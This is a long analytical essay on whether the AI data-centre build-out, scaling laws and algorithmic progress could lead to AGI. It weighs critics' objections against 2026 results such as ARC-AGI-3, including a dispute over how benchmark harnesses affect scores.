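The name "Stargate" now covers more than the joint venture. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* notes that 4.5 gigawatts planned by OpenAI and Oracle apparently fall outside the venture, though OpenAI calls these Stargate sites as well. Oracle owns or will own the hardware at five of the seven US locations, and SoftBank at the other two. Whether Stargate has kept its promise therefore depends on what the name refers to. The legal entity has done much less than the announcement suggested, while OpenAI's data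 centres as a group have progressed more slowly than the rhetoric of early 2025 implied but could still reach their target on time.

Under a newer plan, OpenAI's largest, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is to build a 10-gigawatt campus in Pike County, Ohio, and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, with the first capacity due in 2028 (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). Nvidia had discussed guaranteeing $250 billion for the project, but after investors objected, it agreed to cover only the first phase. CNA's *Nvidia scales back funding guarantee for Ohio OpenAI data center, WSJ reports* gives a figure of under $120 billion for that phase.

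### Do the builders intend AGI?

People who call the build-out a staging ground for autonomous general AI may mean any of three things:

- The companies are building it in order to create AGI.
- The data centres would serve AGI if it came, whatever their builders intend.
- The spending makes sense only if AGI comes.

Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. For example, a company may sincerely intend to build AGI and fail, and AGI could end up running on chips owned by a company with no interest in it.

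Several of the companies have been explicit about their intentions. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank and chairs Stargate, told shareholders in 2024 that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted everyone to have a personal one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he has described as a country of geniuses in a data centre.

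Such statements also help to attract investors and staff, and the vocabulary has spread to organisations that don't build AI. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, an electric utility, connected Colossus 2 to its grid, it said the project would help the United States lead in "Super Intelligence".

Amazon and Alphabet did not mention superintelligence when they reported results for the third quarter of 2026, according to a count kept by Fitzgerald. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, talked instead about customers who buy more storage and networking as they use more AI. Alphabet may still want to build superintelligence, since it owns Google DeepMind, whose researchers have written at length about the route to it from AGI. Meta does talk about superintelligence, but it also told investors that its AI model Muse is expensive to run and will be profitable once it becomes cheaper and its revenue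 grows.

Ordinary demand is large. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue rose 102.6% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and Google's models process almost 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year earlier, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Revenue grew 48% at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and 39% at AWS.

But cloud revenue is not a clean measure of ordinary demand, because some of the biggest cloud customers are AI developers. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, the older SpaceX site in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Heffernan in *SpaceX*. Each of the five largest sites in the table above serves at least one developer whose leaders have named AGI, superintelligence or something close to it as a goal. Amazon can therefore simply be renting out computers at New Carlisle while its tenant there tries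 to build "a country of geniuses". This is less true outside these sites, because the leading AI developers do not use much of the world's AI compute.

How developers use their chips is better evidence of their aims than what they tell investors. Epoch AI has estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments and other research, and none of this includes the compute used to answer customers' questions. The months-long training of one enormous model, which many people imagine a giant data centre doing, was therefore a small part of OpenAI's compute use that year. A large research budget is consistent with wanting much more capable AI, but also with only wanting better products than rivals have.

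A newer use of compute bears more directly on the argument for superintelligence, which expects AI to take over work such as writing code for AI researchers. In July 2026 OpenAI stated that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference, in which its own models write code for its researchers, had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, and if it started at 0.1%, it had reached 10% by July. OpenAI is therefore moving compute quickly towards this work, though the growth rate alone is not enough to tell whether it has become a major use of the company's chips.

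### Would the data centres serve AGI if it came?

This claim is the easiest to support. An AI chip does the same arithmetic whether it is used to train a model, test an idea or answer a customer's query, and one company can take over another's site. xAI built Colossus 1 for its own models, and a competitor now uses all of it. Chan and colleagues likewise assume only the inference compute that OpenAI already has when they estimate that it could run millions of automated researchers.

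The newest hardware is also becoming better suited to running AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves. Besides arithmetic, agents depend on the chips' memory and on how fast the chips exchange data. Using an index that includes both, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone.

Chips wear out or become obsolete, so how much of today's hardware could run AGI depends on when AGI arrives. Alphabet assumes a useful life of six years for its servers and seven to 40 for its data centres. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment. Most of the hardware bought in 2026 would still be available if AGI arrived in 2028. If it arrived in 2040, that hardware would have been retired long before, though many of the buildings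 and their power connections could be used for newer equipment.

The claim holds equally for a data centre whose owner only wants to sell cloud services. It matters for how fast AGI could spread once built, but it gives no reason to think that anyone will build it.

### Does the spending make sense only if AGI comes?

This is hard to maintain for Amazon. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years. This bold forecast assumes that companies will use far more AI than they do now, but not that AI will be able to do everything their employees do. Microsoft's choices also point to near-term demand. About 75% of its latest quarterly capital expenditure went on short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier, which UDN interprets as a preference for equipment that quickly brings in revenue.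 Microsoft spent less than planned that quarter because some suppliers delivered capacity late, and it expects to make up part of the shortfall in 2027.

OpenAI is more exposed because it does not make a profit, and a 20-year lease on 10 gigawatts commits it to a scale far beyond its present business. But even OpenAI could use all that capacity without AGI if AI became much cheaper and more useful at ordinary office work, a scenario similar to Genewein and colleagues' "Cognitive Industrialization". It is much harder to say whether revenue would then repay the cost, but outcomes other than AGI could justify the spending.

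Some customers can also end their contracts early. Google agreed to rent about 110,000 of SpaceX's chips until June 2029 for $920 million a month, but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice after an initial period. A company can sign such a contract because it is short of chips this year, whatever it believes about 2029. The size of the build-out is therefore weak evidence that the people paying for it expect AGI, and even weaker evidence that they are right.

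## How much capability does more computing power buy?

The argument's second premise, that more compute yields more capable AI, goes back to experiments that predate the build-out. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and measured how badly each predicted text it had not seen. The error fell along a smooth curve as models, data and compute grew. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such results.

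Before each word (strictly, each token), the model gives every possible next word a probability. Its error on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. An average error of 2.0 means the model typically gives the right word a probability of about 13.5%.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula:

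L = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

L is the average error, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to their results, and α and β are unrelated to those in METR's formula. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text, because no model can always predict the next word. The second term is the extra error from having too small a model, and the third is the extra error from having too little text.

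Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it is trained on, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against data. Kaplan's team advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow at the same rate, so that ten times the compute supports a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies traced the Kaplan team's different answer to its small test models and to how it counted parameters and set up training.

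When a developer splits the budget in the best way, the error above the floor falls as a power of compute. Gundlach and colleagues give Hoffmann's exponent as 0.154, so ten times the compute leaves 10^−0.154, or about 70%, of that error. For an imaginary model with an error of 2.0 and a floor of 1.7, the results are:

| Training compute | Error above the floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.30 | 2.00 |
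| 10× | 0.21 | 1.91 |
| 100× | 0.15 | 1.85 |
| 1,000× | 0.10 | 1.80 |

Developers valued scaling laws because they could fit a curve to cheap training runs and estimate the error of an expensive one before paying for it. But the curve forecasts only how well a model predicts text, not how low the error must be for the model to write a working program, let alone do research.

### What reasoning models changed

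Both papers describe pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This was long the most expensive stage. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. After pre-training, developers train such models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Developers can now put more compute into this later stage or into longer reasoning when the model is in use, and Hoffmann's formula covers neither. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

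The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI, while models without reasoning have gained only 6 points a year. An earlier analysis in Epoch AI's newsletter found that the rate rose in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15. The best model in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is 16 points above GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier.

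The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 still describe pre-training, but much of the recent progress came from other sources.

### A million times the compute

Toby Ord sees the same scaling laws as bad news. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, that each halving of the remaining error has taken about a million times as much compute. Developers have managed one such increase. A second halving would take another millionfold increase, and Ord doubts that anyone will achieve a third.

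The compute needed to halve the remaining error depends on what counts as remaining error. Needing a million times the compute for each halving corresponds to an exponent of 0.05, which Kaplan's team found when they fitted the total error without an irreducible floor. If that floor is subtracted first, halving the rest takes far less, about 90 times the compute with Hoffmann's exponent and about 1,700 times with the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured in their own small models. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a 90-fold increase takes three years and a millionfold increase takes nine. Ord is right that each further halving multiplies the required compute again, whichever exponent one uses.

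The usual reply is that a small drop in prediction error can bring a large gain on real tasks, which are what people pay for. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that goes wrong on 1% of steps finishes 37% of the time, and one that goes wrong on 0.5% finishes 61% of the time. Halving the error rate also doubles the length of the longest task the system completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138. This example only shows how the reply could be right, because errors in predicting words are not the same as failed steps.

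*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides some evidence that each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the length of task a model can handle by roughly the same factor. It examines two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods for every model but different amounts of compute. The relationship held over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after a correction for Llama's larger models, which had trained on no more text than the smaller ones.

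This is much better for developers than Ord's curve, but it rests on two families, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them. The line also levels off somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the result decisive.

### From compute to the capabilities index

Cunningham and colleagues offer a more general conversion. They take Epoch AI's data on many models and fit a straight line between the ECI and the natural logarithm of training compute. The slope is about 6.5, so:

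ECI gain = 6.5 × ln(growth in effective compute)

The score rises with the natural logarithm of effective compute, so multiplying it by ten adds about 15 points and doubling it adds 4.5. In Aschenbrenner's table, the largest training cluster grows tenfold between 2026 and 2028. If a developer used all of that growth for one training run and changed nothing else, its model would gain about 15 points, which is about as much as the best models now gain in a year.

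The same formula allows a rough check against the observed rate of progress. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, and a common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Effective compute should therefore grow by a factor of 12 to 15 a year, which corresponds to a gain of 16 to 18 points. The observed gain is 14 to 15 points a year.

That looks like a good match, but the inputs and the result come from different periods. The estimate for algorithms uses data up to 2023, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024. The index rose by 14 to 15 points a year only after that. In the earlier period, which the inputs describe best, it rose by about 8 points a year, half of what the formula predicts. (Epoch AI itself advises caution about scores from before 2023.)

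The check also assumes that a gain in algorithms has exactly the same effect as an equal gain in compute at every scale, and that the slope reflects the effect of compute alone. If the models with more compute also tended to have better algorithms, the fitted slope includes some of the effect of those algorithms, and the true slope is lower.

Applied in reverse, the formula implies that a rise of 14 to 15 points corresponds to effective compute growing by a factor of about 9 to 10 a year. It can't separate the share of that growth due to algorithms from the share due to training compute. Algorithms contribute a factor of only about 2 if training compute still grows by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, but they account for all of the growth if training compute has stopped growing.

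### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers who have tried to measure this directly disagree almost as widely. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), collects the main estimates, including two from papers he led. The highest estimate in the table below comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley.

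| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 3× to 3.5× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6×, 10× or 20×, depending on the method | 2× to 400× |
| Ho's best guess, Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
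| MIRI | All training, catching up | 16× to 60× | |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites Dario Amodei's 2025 guess that algorithmic progress was about 4× a year. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain since GPT-2, which works out at about 2.5× a year.

Some of the spread comes from definitions. MIRI measures catching up, which is how much less compute a later developer needs to match a level already reached. That developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, which is called distillation. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance using 3% of its training compute. Distillation needs an existing large model, so it can't by itself advance the frontier. High estimates of catch-up are therefore a poor guide to how quickly the best models improve.

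The data are also thin. Developers rarely publish their training compute, and many estimates are based on trend lines fitted to only a handful of models. Ho gives the example of xAI's Grok 4 and GPT-5, which came out a month later and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from this pair would give an implausible 240-millionfold gain in a year. Ho's own 2024 estimate assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

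Ho also doubts that "algorithmic" is the right word. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, have broadly similar designs, yet if efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient. He thinks most of the gains came from better training data. Developers now filter and rewrite their text, generate more of it with other models, and pay specialist companies for examples and practice problems. One of these companies, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion.

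### Do better algorithms need bigger machines?

Ho's 2024 paper estimated that pre-training efficiency rose 22,000-fold in total between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find out which inventions produced that gain. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested cut it by a factor of 7.9, well below the 21.7 that multiplying the separate results would give.

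Adding other researchers' estimates for changes the team had not tested, including better data, brought the total to a factor of about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

The team then compared transformers with LSTMs at different scales. LSTMs are an older design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get down to a high error that small models can reach, and 29 times as much to get to a lower one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. If that trend continued to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the change from LSTMs to early transformers would account for a factor of 352. The switch from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's, which also matters more at scale, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributes 2.6.

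Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it, measured in orders of magnitude. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny training run by today's standards, all the progress since 2012 gives only about a 20-fold gain.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a few old inventions have produced larger and larger gains as developers bought more compute. They show that the same series of ever-larger transformers improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. A figure such as "3× a year" suggests instead that researchers find improvements steadily and that anyone can use them. Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Genewein and colleagues attribute gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes that add up.

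For the argument about data centres, the finding cuts both ways. It makes the build-out more important, since better algorithms would need bigger machines to show their worth. It also makes the argument more fragile. Earlier sections treated compute and algorithms as separate factors, so that if chips ran short, better methods would keep effective compute growing. But if the gains depend on scale, a shortage of chips slows both. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

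C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving A beyond 100 has no effect unless T also increases. A million automated researchers confined to today's chips would soon reach this limit. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, adds that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test. This bears on whether the need for experiments would hold back an intelligence explosion, which is discussed later.

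The experiments do not establish this for today's frontier models. The models tested had at most 29 million parameters, and Ho objects that the team extrapolated its trend lines across about five orders of magnitude. The total depends heavily on the slope for LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale, and better tuning might reveal a smaller gap. The work also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. The team did not test changes in training data, which Ho considers the main source of progress.

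Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scale, but suggest this may be because employers kept buying more chips, which gave researchers little reason to look for methods that suit small runs. Human or automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for different methods, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If this explanation is right, the dependence on scale comes partly from the build-out itself and need not limit progress afterwards.

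### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's 2025 releases do not fit any of these accounts neatly. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, but Ord cites press reports that the company was disappointed with it. The model was worse than expected at quite a few things. OpenAI did not present it as a frontier model and soon announced plans to retire it. Ord concludes that returns to pre-training had already started to decline, though he grants that this is hard to measure and that some people find GPT-4.5 very impressive.

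GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI judged that it had probably used less training compute. Similarly, Ho wrote in February 2026 that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

This counts against the view that each better model will come from a larger training run. It also counts against the strong form of scale dependence, under which better methods should have achieved little without more compute. Ho thinks better data explain the improvement more easily. Reinforcement learning probably helped too. He cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on mathematics and science benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute.

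The case is weaker evidence against the broader claim that compute drives progress. Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and the experiments that produced GPT-5's methods ran on the rest. A company can use a growing stock of chips to find a better training method, then need fewer chips to train a model with it. It remains unclear how often that can happen. If reinforcement learning started with little compute, developers could multiply that amount many times without increasing the total, but only until it became a large part of the total.

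### The price of longer reasoning

Reasoning models also moved some of the cost from training to use. Ord compares pre-training to an employee's education, which the employer pays for once, and inference to the hours spent on each job, which the employer pays for every time. By his calculation, a developer who replaces a tenfold increase in pre-training with longer reasoning has to pay about ten times as much for every use. Replacing two increases the size of the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, each about a hundredfold, would make every use 10,000 times as expensive. Work that might have cost a dollar an hour would then cost $10,000 an hour, far more than hiring a person. In one extreme case, a preview of OpenAI's o3 wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a task that Ord's ten-year-old child could do in minutes.

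Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the burden may not last, because the price of a given level of capability falls quickly. It agrees with Ord that longer reasoning is often a cheaper way to solve a task than more reinforcement learning, if the model can solve it at all. But reinforcement learning also lets models do things they could not do before with any amount of extra reasoning.

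The fall in prices is well documented, but its speed depends on the test. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, while the price of reaching other milestones fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite two later estimates, one of 5-fold to 10-fold a year and the other of 13-fold. If prices fell tenfold each year, they would offset Ord's 10,000-fold burden in four years.

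By then, however, the best model would be newer and more expensive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that prices for a fixed level of performance fell fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. If the first system able to automate AI research is very expensive to run, its developer will have to wait for prices to fall, or build many more data centres, before running millions of copies.

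## Can today's AI methods reach general intelligence at all?

Several well-known AI researchers think that present methods (training models to predict text, then training them on problems with checkable answers) will not reach AGI, however many chips developers buy. If they are right, the argument from data centres fails at its third premise, unless someone finds a better method to run on the same machines. The results of 2026 are stronger evidence against some of their objections than against others.

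### A model of the world

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta to develop what he calls world models at his start-up AMI. A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, including how the system's own actions would change it. LeCun thinks AI has to learn such a model by observing the world and interacting with it, and he considers language models a dead end.

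He supports this with arithmetic set out in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, which at three bytes each is 60 terabytes of text. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years of life, and the eyes send the brain around two megabytes a second, or roughly 100 terabytes over that time. By this estimate, a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes alone than a language model gets from its training text.

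The comparison shows that people learn from much more than text, but it does not show that intelligence requires all the other data. Most of what a child sees in one second is nearly identical to what it saw the second before. Children born blind develop general intelligence without any visual data.

LeCun's claim would be hard to defend if a system built on a language model could learn how an unfamiliar environment works by acting in it, and then plan successfully. Evidence from physical environments is still limited. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. This is a real job, but it is repetitive, and the robot still failed once in every 25 attempts. A robot that could tidy a kitchen it had never seen, after as little practice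 as a teenager needs, would be much stronger evidence against LeCun's claim. Simple video games currently provide better evidence than robots do.

### Generalisation beyond the training data

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training data and fail unpredictably on others. More data then covers more cases without curing the weakness. Marcus wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, like those in ordinary computer programs. (He also doubts that the data centres will pay for themselves, which is a separate question.)

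Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, sees a similar problem. In November 2025 he compared AI models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every problem and then struggles in a real job (Buntz, 2026, *The gunslinger's dilemma*). "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he said.

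It is hard to test in general whether models generalise worse than people, but *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives a more precise version of the claim. It holds that today's reasoning models can automate work in a field if the underlying model knows enough about the field and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is right. People can reason about things they know almost nothing about. If this is correct, models should fail at unfamiliar tasks that people find easy. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, designed a test of such tasks.

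### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as symmetry, gravity and the fact that objects persist. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

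The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept the other 110 private. It tested each game on ten members of the public and included only those that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people finished each one, but a typical person may not be able to finish them all.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

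score for a level = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions a typical successful person took and a is the number the AI took. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. A run ends once the AI has used about five times the human number of actions, so an AI that finished every level just before the cut-off would score about 4%.

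When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. It finished at most about an eighth of the levels, with later levels counted more heavily, as they are in the test's scoring. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July and that Claude Opus 5 then raised the record to 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software it was run with.

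### The dispute over the harness

This software, called a harness, determines what a model sees at each turn, what it remembers and which tools it can use. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, only the model's visible reply carries over from one turn to the next, so the model loses the private reasoning behind its last move. Once the record of the game exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part.

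OpenAI objected to this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had been tested without keeping its reasoning between moves, so it had to work out the game almost from scratch each time. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and had it summarise older material when space ran short, which is called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

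In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on 55 of the private games. Its Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features that its developer designed for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different amounts of reasoning, including these (with costs to the nearest thousand dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
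|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row. With the adapter but with reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 34 points higher than it did with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Many outlets, including The Next Web, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. In the same harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

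Harnesses deserve distrust because their designers can build their own understanding of a task into them. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

The Provider Adapter is different because it gives the model no hints about the games. It uses features available to any developer to preserve the model's own reasoning, much as a person playing the same game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. The 99.9% score is therefore the better guide to whether present methods can produce a system that solves these games, while the 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies. Better harnesses also help models other than Astra. According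 to The Next Web, one built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

### What Astra's games show about the objections

With maximum reasoning and the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure even after AI could solve the games, but that expectation proved wrong in less than six months.

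Astra recorded the position of objects, the rules and its unfinished plans in a compact notation it invented as it played. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote programs for particular games, including a maze game for which it wrote one program to find routes and then others to handle combat and moving guards. Marcus could fairly reply that Astra relied heavily on explicit symbols, as he has long said AI must. But a neural network trained by present methods produced those symbols without anyone building them in by hand, which counts against the claim that such networks need a separately designed symbolic part.

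The result also counts against the strong version of LeCun's objection. Astra learned how unfamiliar environments worked and predicted them well enough to plan, so a system based on a language model can build some kind of world model. But the games are far simpler than a kitchen. Their rules are fixed, nothing moves until the player acts, and each has a definite end. Language models might still be able to handle worlds with a few clear rules but not the physical world.

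Training on similar games could also explain some of the improvement. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the successful attempts. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, by accident or design, with its two earlier tests. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used those tests' number-to-colour code, though nobody had given it the code or named the test. If OpenAI trained Astra on many games of this type, its score is weaker evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize made the private games deliberately different from the public ones, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

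ARC Prize regards Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that it is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By some measures, Astra is still far from efficient. Its best run cost about $340 a game, while the human testers received about $13 a game, plus $5 for each one they finished.

### Mathematics and other checkable work

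Astra's results in mathematics are as striking. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems with answers a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set launched in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on a corrected version.

Models have also produced work for which no answer key existed. Genewein and colleagues cite a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They also cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Another of their examples is the conversion of Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

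Work of this kind is hard to explain as memorisation, but it meets both conditions in *ARC-AGI-3*. Mathematics and programming are exceptionally well documented, and a computer can check much of the work. Even the games signal when a level is complete. The strongest results of 2026 therefore do not refute the claim that models depend on knowledge and clear feedback. A better test would be work such as running a company or settling a diplomatic dispute, where feedback arrives late and people disagree about what it means. If AI improved as quickly at such work as it has in mathematics, this objection would be very hard to defend.

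### Are ideas scarcer than chips?

In the interview in which he described the student, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could improve models by using a known recipe at a larger scale. He thinks AI has now returned to an age of research, with much larger computers, and doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform the field.

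Sutskever would be wrong if a developer kept its methods the same, used a hundred times as much compute and got a system that learned new jobs as easily as people do. Nobody has run that experiment, because companies change their methods and scale at the same time. OpenAI, for example, attributes Astra to years of research and "big bets" on several stages of training.

The history of the first ARC test, which Chollet introduced in 2019, supports him. Models that only predicted text made little progress on it for five years, despite enormous growth in training compute, and they still do poorly. Results improved sharply when models began to reason at length before answering. Critics who said in 2023 that larger text predictors would not be enough were right about this test. But AI companies developed the missing reasoning method themselves and ran it on the kind of chips they were already buying.

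The same could happen again, so the build-out might still lead to AGI even if present methods cannot. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, and LeCun's world models are neural networks that also need chips to train. Buntz raises the possibility that a fundamentally new approach would leave companies with chips designed for the wrong kind of model. The risk is greater for highly specialised chips than for those that can run many kinds of neural network.

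Sutskever's objection casts more doubt on the timetable. Compute grows fairly regularly and can be projected a few years ahead, but no one can predict in the same way when a new idea will arrive. Genewein and colleagues think AI could keep advancing quickly, but they consider it equally possible that the current approach will reach its limits by the end of the decade.

### Learning on the job

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, is a milder critic. In an October 2025 interview, he estimated that AGI was about a decade away. He said AI systems still lacked several abilities, including good computer use and continual learning, but he thought the problems were solvable, though difficult.

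AI models have become better at using computers since then. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of tasks on an ordinary computer, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Continual learning is the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training ends. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it does not improve with experience as a new employee does. The obvious way to prove Karpathy wrong would be to show that an AI system can improve as much as a good new hire over six months in a job, without its developer retraining it.

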